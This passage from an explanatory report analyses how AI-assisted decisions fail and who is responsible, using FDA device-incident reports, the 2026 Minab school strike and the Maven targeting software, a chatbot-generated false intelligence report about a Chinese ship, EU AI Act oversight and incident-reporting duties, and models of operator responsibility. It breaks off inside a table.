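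The calculation shows only that selective reporting could explain the whole ratio. Use problems may well be more dangerous, because a wrong setting can go unnoticed until the patient has been treated, whereas everyone in the room notices when a scanner stops working. To find out, someone would have to record harmless use errors as carefully as harmful ones, for example by observing a random sample of sessions.

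Every harm also has the same weight in the ratio. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. Two patients died. In one of those cases, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings, and the scan missed a leaking heart valve.

### Who decides that the user was at fault

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary. The manufacturer usually knows the device best, but it also has an interest in which cause is reported. One company wrote that its system had "functioned as designed" and that the event was a use error. Fogarty used the same phrase about Aegis, whose screens did not show the captain an aircraft's altitude.

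Five of the reports concern people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The result may have been correct, since the heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack, and the label warned that the device does not detect heart attacks. The manufacturer blamed use error, and Lyell's team classed the events as contraindicated use, meaning use for a purpose the instructions rule out. But when several frightened people take "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong, the substitution test suggests that the display is at fault. One user, who had a completely blocked artery, put off going to hospital because of the result. The label's warning did not reach these users, who might have noticed one on the result screen.

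The categories add up to 100% only because the method assigns each event a single cause, which hides this kind of combination. In another report, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. A later review approved the plan, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The event counts as one user input error, though a larger screen, a confirmation prompt or a more careful review might each have prevented it.

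### Newer analyses and missing details

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. Of all the reports, 91% were labelled "malfunction".

That figure reflects the labels chosen by whoever filed the reports, so it does not confirm Lyell's 93%. Babic and colleagues found that many of the "malfunctions" were mistakes by users or analysts, such as the use of an expired test strip. The only two reports labelled "death" described deaths that the families did not connect with the device. Reports that do describe a fatal event can also lack the "death" label. Reviewers read 1,000 reports on all kinds of devices that appeared to describe a patient's death, and 23%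 had a different label or none. The FDA routinely reviews every report labelled as a death, so a wrong label can keep a fatal event out of that review.

Babic and colleagues also object to the "injury" label on a report about a heart scan analysis that wrongly came back negative, because an analyst made the mistake, not the software. The objection seems too strict. Manufacturers must report injuries to which user error contributed, and the treating doctor received a wrong result either way. The label records what happened to the patient, not whether a person or the software caused it.

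Many reports lack the context needed to check a diagnosis of the failure. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Without knowing where an event happened, an investigator cannot determine whether the model suited the patients there. Suitability mattered a great deal for the Epic sepsis alert.

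Reports that combine several events can be even less informative. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 such summaries, covering 159,503 events with devices of all kinds. The manufacturer identified no device or use problem in 57% of the summaries and chose the code "insufficient information" in 38%. Delay also makes reports less informative, because the manufacturer may have updated the software involved before reporting the event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* reports that manufacturers sent over 400,000 reports more than six months after learning of the event.

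Studies of recalls use the same codes. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and concluded that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. That conclusion is stronger than their data support, because usage problems were on record for only slightly more of the recalled devices (12) than software problems (11) or output problems (10), and a code on record doesn't show that the problem led to the recall. Devices with usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. The code "Insufficient information" was almost as strong a predictor, at 3.1.

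### More reports after adding AI

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the first three years of sales. After the company announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least 10 people were injured, and most of these reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place.

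That is roughly nine times as many reports a year. But the reports don't include how many operations surgeons performed with the system. If that number also grew ninefold, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored. The FDA warns against using these reports to compare event rates over time.

Even if the rate did rise, AI may not be the reason. According to Reuters, the machine-learning part identifies anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. Tracking an instrument's position is a different task, so the system could have a serious fault outside the AI. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that either the system or its AI caused the injuries. The reports can't establish whether they did, but 10 injuries and a recurring complaint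 are a good reason to examine the machines and their logs.

### Failures that no one reports

A small number of reports is not evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recorded adverse events for only 36 of 691 AI devices. The other 655 may be safe, little used, or used by people who did not report problems. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that staff may not connect an event with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work in places where reporting is uncommon.

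Even conscientious staff would miss some failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every patient an 80% chance of a disease that only 30% of them have. Each healthy patient could be one of the 20% expected not to have the disease, so no single case reveals a malfunction. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it and then have nothing to report. MAUDE is therefore a poor source of evidence on alert fatigue, or on the kind of harm that the City group found in breast screening by comparing thousands of readings.

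### What an incident report should record

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields in a published report, which include the device's model and lot numbers, the operator, problem codes and free-text descriptions. There is no dedicated field for the software version, the input, the output or what was on the screen, so these details appear only if someone writes them in the description. An investigator would need at least seven pieces of information to distinguish the causes discussed so far.

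| Item | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with times | Whether data was wrong, missing or late, and whether correcting it changes the output |
| Model and software version, with settings | Whether an update or a local setting introduced the fault |
| Output | Whether the model was wrong in this case |
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the user could have seen the output, and in what form |
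| User's judgement before seeing the output | Whether the advice changed the user's mind |
| Action taken | Whether the user followed the advice, rejected it or slipped while carrying out a decision |
| Outcome, and how someone confirmed it | Whether the advice and the decision were right |

For an injury involving TruDi, the record would include the patient's scan, the software version, the instrument position the system calculated and the position it displayed. If the calculated position was wrong, engineers could run the same inputs through the version without AI. If that version made the same error, the added AI could not be the sole cause. If the displayed position was right, investigators would examine what the surgeon saw and understood.

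The user's earlier judgement is the hardest item to obtain. A surgeon cannot write down a belief before each movement, and hindsight may bias what the surgeon remembers after an injury. In slower work, such as reading scans, software could prompt users to record a first opinion in a random sample of cases. Sampling would limit the extra work and any effect on how people use the advice.

Even perfect incident reports would not give failure rates, because they leave out the times when nothing went wrong. To calculate those rates, hospitals would need to count uses and keep the same records for a sample of uneventful cases. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Hospitals may take on some of the monitoring. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with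 the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, is recruiting US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to decide how they would notice a failing device and who would have the authority to switch it off.

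## The Minab school strike: outdated data and reliance on software to catch it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Outsiders have less evidence about this failure than about most of the events in MAUDE, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 21 September 2026. Most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Investigators of the *Vincennes* could replay the ship's tapes, but no comparable record of what the Minab planners saw is public.

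### What is established

Bloomberg's fullest account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. There has been no final count. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children.

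Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so it was apparently not hit by a stray missile meant for the Revolutionary Guard base next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives their reasoning). The question is therefore how a school came to be on a list of military targets.

By September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, although its own early assessments had suggested within a week of the strike that it was responsible. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reported that investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual in-depth review of the satellite images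 and other intelligence. An official told CNN that the inquiry had replaced that review, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years.

### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

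Just Security writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target, a classification left over from its time as part of the base. US planners take such labels from MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. A US government watchdog found in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

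Bloomberg's earlier article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), reports that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a separate digital tool that had no link to MIDB. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

Before the war, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old label. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources and helps officers choose targets and coordinate operations. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. The Minab site became a recommended target for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

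### Imperfect information or an imperfect system

Santoro, who also blamed poor records for the weak results of Epic's sepsis alert, attributes the Minab strike to imperfect information rather than an imperfect system. On this view, the outdated data would have misled anyone, with or without AI.

Earlier experience supports part of this. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and starting in 2017, intelligence staff spent more than a year updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab error. They thought it came from a common human mistake in wartime.

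But the outdated database entry would have misled only someone who relied on it. An analyst who looked at images of the site in 2019 could see that it had changed. A paper file with the same label would have been as misleading as Maven, and a recent photograph would have shown the error in either.

Santoro's distinction also depends on what counts as the system. If the system is Maven alone, the bad information came from outside it. If it also includes the databases and the people who maintain them, the system already held a correct observation but failed to pass it on. The wider definition is more useful for preventing another strike like this one because it points to a specific repair, connecting the analysts' tools to the database, rather than a general need for "better data."

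### Warnings that commanders reportedly overrode

The case that people failed to verify the target became stronger in July, when CNN reported that the military's software had warned them. According to Aydogan's summary of the report, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026), alerts in the target-development system indicated that information about some Iranian sites was old and needed checking, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Sofokleous10's *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (2026), a Greek account of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before it could go on the strike list.

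Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but public accounts do not show whether it vetted this one.

If commanders read the software's warning and went ahead, they were accepting a known risk rather than trusting the software too much. The UN experts took a similar view. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

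It is harder to say how commanders interpreted the warning. A notice that a record is old is weak evidence that a particular building is no longer military. Suppose 500 of 1,000 targets carry the notice and 5 of those 500 are no longer military. Someone who ignores every notice will be right about 99% of the flagged targets, while someone who checks them will usually find nothing wrong, which is how alert fatigue develops. But ignoring them all would mean attacking five civilian buildings, so a 1% chance of error does not justify skipping the check. The real numbers are not public, nor is any evidence of whether commanders dismissed these warnings out of habit or considered them and chose speed.

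### What staff expected of Maven

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a different problem. They said some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an omission error due to automation bias. The absence of a flag is reassuring only if the software is designed to check for such problems.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. This is a good answer to a charge of technical fault, because Maven's lack of a check on the age of records was not a malfunction if nobody had asked for that check.

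Software can meet its contract and still be part of an interaction failure if its users misunderstand what it does. The same two people said that users of tools like Maven often understand them differently from what the contract says, and few targeting staff are likely to have read the contract. To judge who was responsible for the misunderstanding, investigators would need to see the training materials and the screens, and find out whether Maven showed the date of each record and whether anyone had told staff that it checked for old data.

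The Bloomberg and CNN accounts could both be true of different people at different stages, although they seem to conflict. Bloomberg reported that staff expected a flag that did not come, while CNN reported that commanders overrode one that did. According to CNN, the warnings were in the targeting databases and the target-development system, but no public account establishes whether Maven also displayed them. If it did not, staff who knew about the warnings might reasonably have assumed that a record without one in Maven was current. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why staff expected a flag, a question Bloomberg could not settle.

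The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for the data fault. It comes from officials describing what "some" colleagues believed, after a disaster that would be convenient to blame on a contractor's product. The over-reliance also may not have been mainly on software. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's article, cites a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry who said they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of too much confidence. Someone who thinks the record is right has no reason to look for a warning, even if the software can provide one.

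### The same data without Maven

The database would have mislabeled the school even without Maven. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list of targets, and a planner searching the database by hand would have found the school listed as one of the navy's facilities. The old targets in Syria and North Korea also make it likely that this kind of error could happen without Maven.

Before the attack on Iran, Maven let staff do in several minutes much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets, which used to take hours. The slower process might also have missed the school, because a planner could spend hours on a list without opening a photograph. The work included judging how each target served the aims of the operation, which is a different task from checking whether a building's database entry is still correct.

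Maven could still have contributed by speeding up the process. A slower process might have produced a shorter target list for the first day, and a fixed site of uncertain value might have been left off. Nobody has published the ranking, so we cannot tell how close the Minab site was to being excluded.

### The same software with more time

The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. But staff had not corrected the record in the almost seven years after the analyst's remark, even though they reviewed the building repeatedly.

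A few more days would not have been enough to update every target either. If the North Korean effort covered 4,000 targets in a year, it averaged about 11 a day, and at that rate 1,000 targets would take three months. But that effort included collecting new images and other intelligence. Looking at an existing image of one building takes minutes, and the warnings had already flagged which records to check. More time would therefore have helped mostly by removing the reason for overriding the warnings.

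More human reviewers might also have helped. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, the Pentagon set up teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut most of those teams, and Centcom's shrank from 10 people to 1. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The team's reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target.

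Officials attributed the missing review to the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Restoring the nine posts would have achieved little if commanders still did not consult the team. Bloomberg also says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school. Still, of the safeguards the Pentagon had weakened, the review was the one designed most directly to find civilians near a target.

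### The check added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

This is some evidence that a check was feasible, but it does not show that the check would have saved the school. The function would have needed access to something that contradicted the label, such as a satellite image, a public map or the analyst's remark. If it had compared only the entries in MIDB, it might have missed the error because the entries agreed with each other. Somebody would also have had to act on the flag, and commanders had reportedly already overridden warnings, though a warning that a site has a playground would be harder to dismiss than one that its record is old.

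The Pentagon could test the new function by running it on the data as it stood on 27 February. The test would need to include the other targets as well as Minab, since people would soon ignore a function that flagged half of them. The public account includes no figures for correct flags or false alarms.

The addition of the check suggests that this kind of software can detect such errors, but it doesn't prove that Maven was defective without it. Companies often improve a product after an accident that someone else caused.

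### How both causes could be necessary

If MIDB had correctly listed the building as a school, planners would have had no reason to propose it, whatever they believed about Maven. Even with the wrong label, someone might have looked at a recent image and taken the school off the list if staff had known that Maven did not check for old data. If so, the data fault and the misplaced trust were both necessary for the strike, and blaming one does not reduce the contribution of the other, as with wrong advice and its acceptance in the earlier arithmetic. Palantir can be right that the data was bad, but that does not rule out that its users expected too much of the software.

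The data fault is the better supported of the two claims. Satellite images and several separate news reports confirm it. However, the UN experts reported that the US was relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If planners had that as a separate reason to attack the building, a correct label might not have stopped them. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN described an outdated record instead.

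Misplaced trust in Maven was a necessary cause of the strike only if a more sceptical member of staff would have had the time to check the target and the authority to be heard. CNN's account makes that doubtful. If senior commanders were willing to override a written warning, they might also have overruled a junior officer who doubted a target. The commanders' decision not to verify is therefore a stronger candidate for a necessary cause than the staff's beliefs about the software, though the evidence for both comes from anonymous sources.

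### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another incident during the war, the AI reportedly produced the error itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes a report circulated that spring that wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined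 the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026).

As far as anyone has shown, the software at Minab passed on an error that was already in the database. The sources in the ship's case blame the chatbot's interpretation of the data. Investigators would have to read the manifest and the other intelligence the chatbot used to confirm that, since those could also have been wrong. The two errors needed separate fixes, since correcting MIDB would not have prevented the error about the ship and a more accurate chatbot would not have corrected the school's label.

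The officials who stopped the boarding traced the claim to its source. Nobody is known to have done this for the school in the days before the strike. But the officials caught the error very late, and the formatting had made it harder to catch because the report looked like any other. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no common standard for catching them. If the report had labeled the claims that came from a chatbot and linked to the original intelligence, its first reader would have had a reason to check them and the means to do so.

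## Human oversight rules: what each diagnosis asks of the person in charge

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had the authority to do so and looked closely at the report behind it. Lawmakers increasingly want someone in a similar position wherever software influences serious decisions about people. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out in some detail what that person must be able to do.

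The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, companies can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each decision, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

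Some of the failures described so far would fall outside these rules even in Europe. The Act excludes purely military systems, so it would not cover software like Maven. Its definition of a deployer also excludes people using a system for personal purposes, so when a patient at home asks a chatbot about a headache, no organisation has to appoint anyone to oversee the conversation.

### What the overseer must be able to do

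Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
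- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

Letting staff override a system does little to prevent errors of omission. When Epic's sepsis model missed a patient, staff had no alert to override and could have found the sepsis only by looking for it unprompted.

The list also includes relying on a system too much, but not relying on it too little. Teaching staff only about automation bias could do harm in clinics like those in the Kenyan trial, where officers often did not fully follow good advice.

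Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks matter as much as the number of people, because a second person who just follows the first adds no protection.

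Under the rules set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think normal use of the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing a system. Better evidence includes a named reviewer with the power to decide and a defined trigger for stepping in. Before the Minab strike, Centcom still had one person working on civilian harm, but no rule required anyone to consult that person.

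### Logs and incident reports

Deployers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, if they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for faults that go unnoticed for longer. The wrong scores in Allegheny County continued for about 30 months, so a deployer that deleted its logs after six months could have replayed only the most recent six months of affected decisions. Software logs may also omit what the user thought before seeing the output, which a good incident record would include.

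Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which preserves the version investigators need for replay and recalculation.

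The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025, and it published a draft that September (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)). Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an AI system counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. For example, a system might wrongly classify a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The doctor's mistake does not remove the duty to report.

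However, the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider would find it hard to call a person's acceptance of wrong advice unexpected, because Article 14 itself warns of automation bias. It is less clear whether the exception covers misread displays. If several people misread the same correct message, the provider could call the first case unexpected, but could hardly say that of the fifth.

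For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Physical harm falls under the EU's medical-device law, which counts use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features as incidents. That law is therefore clearer than the draft AI guidance about confusing displays, which the earlier device reports suggest are a real problem.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system, one event and one cause. Their main concern is interacting AI systems, such as pricing algorithms that push up fuel prices by reacting to each other. The objection is less convincing when a doctor accepts wrong advice, because the draft's test can count both the advice and the doctor's acceptance of it as necessary causes. But their point about single events also applies to the City group's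 work on breast screening, where no single reading would have stood out as a reportable incident.

### When the duties apply

The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Oversight and logging, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
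| Oversight and logging, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Serious-incident reports | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last date is misleading because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until 2027 and 2028. The amendment did not postpone Article 73 itself, but providers will probably have few reports to make under it before then.

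If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the Act does not apply to that model unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old, inaccurate alert without these duties, while an improved version might have to comply.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit the oversight requirements for products such as medical devices if another EU law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these limits, so makers of diagnostic software don't yet know exactly what they will have to do. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so makers shouldn't count on another delay.

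### Matching remedies to diagnoses

A law that applies to every kind of failure can't specify the repair for each one. The table lists a remedy to try first for each of six diagnoses, along with what an overseer would most need.

| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | What the overseer needs | Closest EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | Automatic checks of live inputs against source records | Access to those records | Relevant, representative inputs, if the deployer controls them (Article 26) |
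| Poor model fit | Tests on local cases, then retuning or replacement | Local error rates and the power to suspend use | Understanding the system's limits (Article 14); suspending risky use (Article 26) |
| Misleading display | A new design, tested on typical users | A way to report misreadings | Correct interpretation (Article 14) |
| Excessive trust | Evidence that users can check, or a first judgement before the advice | Information that does not come from the model | Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) |
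| Insufficient trust | Fewer useless alerts and a visible record of accuracy | Feedback on good advice they rejected | None that names the problem |
| Lack of time | Fewer cases per person, or a pause before the action | Authority to delay | Necessary support (Article 26) |

Acting on the wrong diagnosis can do harm. If a hospital responds to a poorly fitting model by telling staff to pay more attention to its alerts, staff will spend more time on false alarms. In Allegheny County, training workers to resist automation bias would not have corrected the faulty database queries. Workers also had access to the original records, which may already have limited the damage.

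### Which remedies work

Training seems to help more when it shows people exactly how a system fails than when it only tells them to be careful. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object, citing it as an example of people trusting machines even when warned not to. It contrasts this with airline pilots, who learn how each automated mode works and can fail, and sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because airlines also have better procedures and select their pilots carefully.

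The 2026 amendment also weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. High-risk systems must still have competent overseers.

Evidence for asking people to record a judgement before they see the advice is mixed. In the re-arrest experiment, it improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of when to follow it. It also can't work for every tool. A doctor can read a scan before seeing the software's marks, but can't record a first opinion about sepsis in a patient nobody has thought to examine.

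The strongest evidence for a redesign comes from the SymptomAI trial, where chatbots did better when they asked patients for more information. That change improved the chatbots' input rather than the user's judgement. Redesigns meant to help people spot wrong advice have had weaker results, although showing them evidence they can check looks more promising than heatmaps.

Reducing the number of alerts helps only if the removed alerts would have been useless. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting repeat sepsis alerts made the model much less accurate. Another option is to leave the model alone and change who has to respond. MetroHealth did this by notifying a pharmacist, with promising results.

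No training or display can compensate for a severe shortage of time. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, points out that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one. At 5 minutes each, 1,000 applications would take one reviewer about 83 hours. If a bank gave one person all of them to review in an eight-hour day, each applicant would get about 29 seconds. A bank that wants real human review would have to hire more reviewers, send them only some cases or process fewer applications.

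### Do the rules assume too much?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public should then be able to review their case.

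Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports his first argument. People accepted wrong advice, dismissed good advice and often did worse than the software alone. Meyer calls it a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two would alone. If the software is the better one, an overseer who can override it may make decisions worse on average. The overseer might still be worth having, for instance to catch rare catastrophic errors, but the deployer would need evidence of that.

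The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism because it does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after providers meet the Act's other requirements, including those on data and accuracy. But it does not expressly require providers to show in a trial that typical users catch typical errors. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without knowing whether anyone would notice a wrong score.

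The main reply to Green is that people can correct software under the right conditions. The Allegheny hotline workers often compensated for wrong scores, and second readers of mammograms corrected some of an AI's mistakes. In both cases, reviewers had their own evidence (the county's records or the images), the time to use it and the authority to disagree. The commanders before the Minab strike also had authority but were under pressure to finalise targets quickly.

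This reply limits Green's first argument but doesn't refute it, because many workplaces lack those conditions. It also has little effect on his second argument. Good reviewers can keep a bad system in use by making its results tolerable, as may have happened in Allegheny County.

Some laws are meant to prevent human review that is only a formality. The EU's data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that are fully automated, and an organisation might try to get around this by adding a person who approves everything. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 therefore counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". A regulator applying this test could look at how long reviewers spend on each case and what information they have. A low override rate alone would not show that the review was a formality, because the software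 might usually be right.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who had no real chance of catching an error can still be blamed for it. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that the human in a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. Blaming the nearest person protects the organisation and the manufacturer, whether or not anyone intended this.

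Elish's idea describes a danger but doesn't establish how often it occurs. It fits the heart-monitor reports, in which the manufacturer blamed use error for a result that misled several people. It fits Minab less well, because blame has shifted among Palantir, the staff who maintained the database and senior commanders.

The AI Act gives overseers some protection because it places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the employees who review decisions for a deployer. But it does not stop an employer from blaming those employees. The draft guidance could make this worse if providers treat "unexpected errors" by users as a reason not to report, since the user's mistake would then be the only explanation on record.

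According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, Wharton School researchers found little agreement in a 2026 survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be responsible for a serious error by an AI system. About a quarter chose the employee using it, a quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Only about 10% chose the vendor, and about the same share were unsure.

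The result only partly supports Elish's idea. Most respondents did not choose the nearest person, but about half chose either that person or the manager one step above. The survey measured opinions about AI errors in general, and leaders might answer differently about a specific case, especially if they had bought the software themselves.

### Measuring an operator's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to the actions of a human-machine system. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines this share as

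Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action taken and Y is everything the automation measured and computed. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an action with two options, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the action is certain and 1 if both options are equally likely. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the automation did. The score is 0 if no uncertainty remains, which means the person added nothing of their own, and 1 if knowing what the automation did doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

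Suppose an alarm tells an operator to shut down a machine half the time and to keep it running the other half, and the operator follows both instructions equally often. Both actions are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 and the score depends only on how often the operator follows the alarm.

| How often the operator follows the alarm | Responsibility score |
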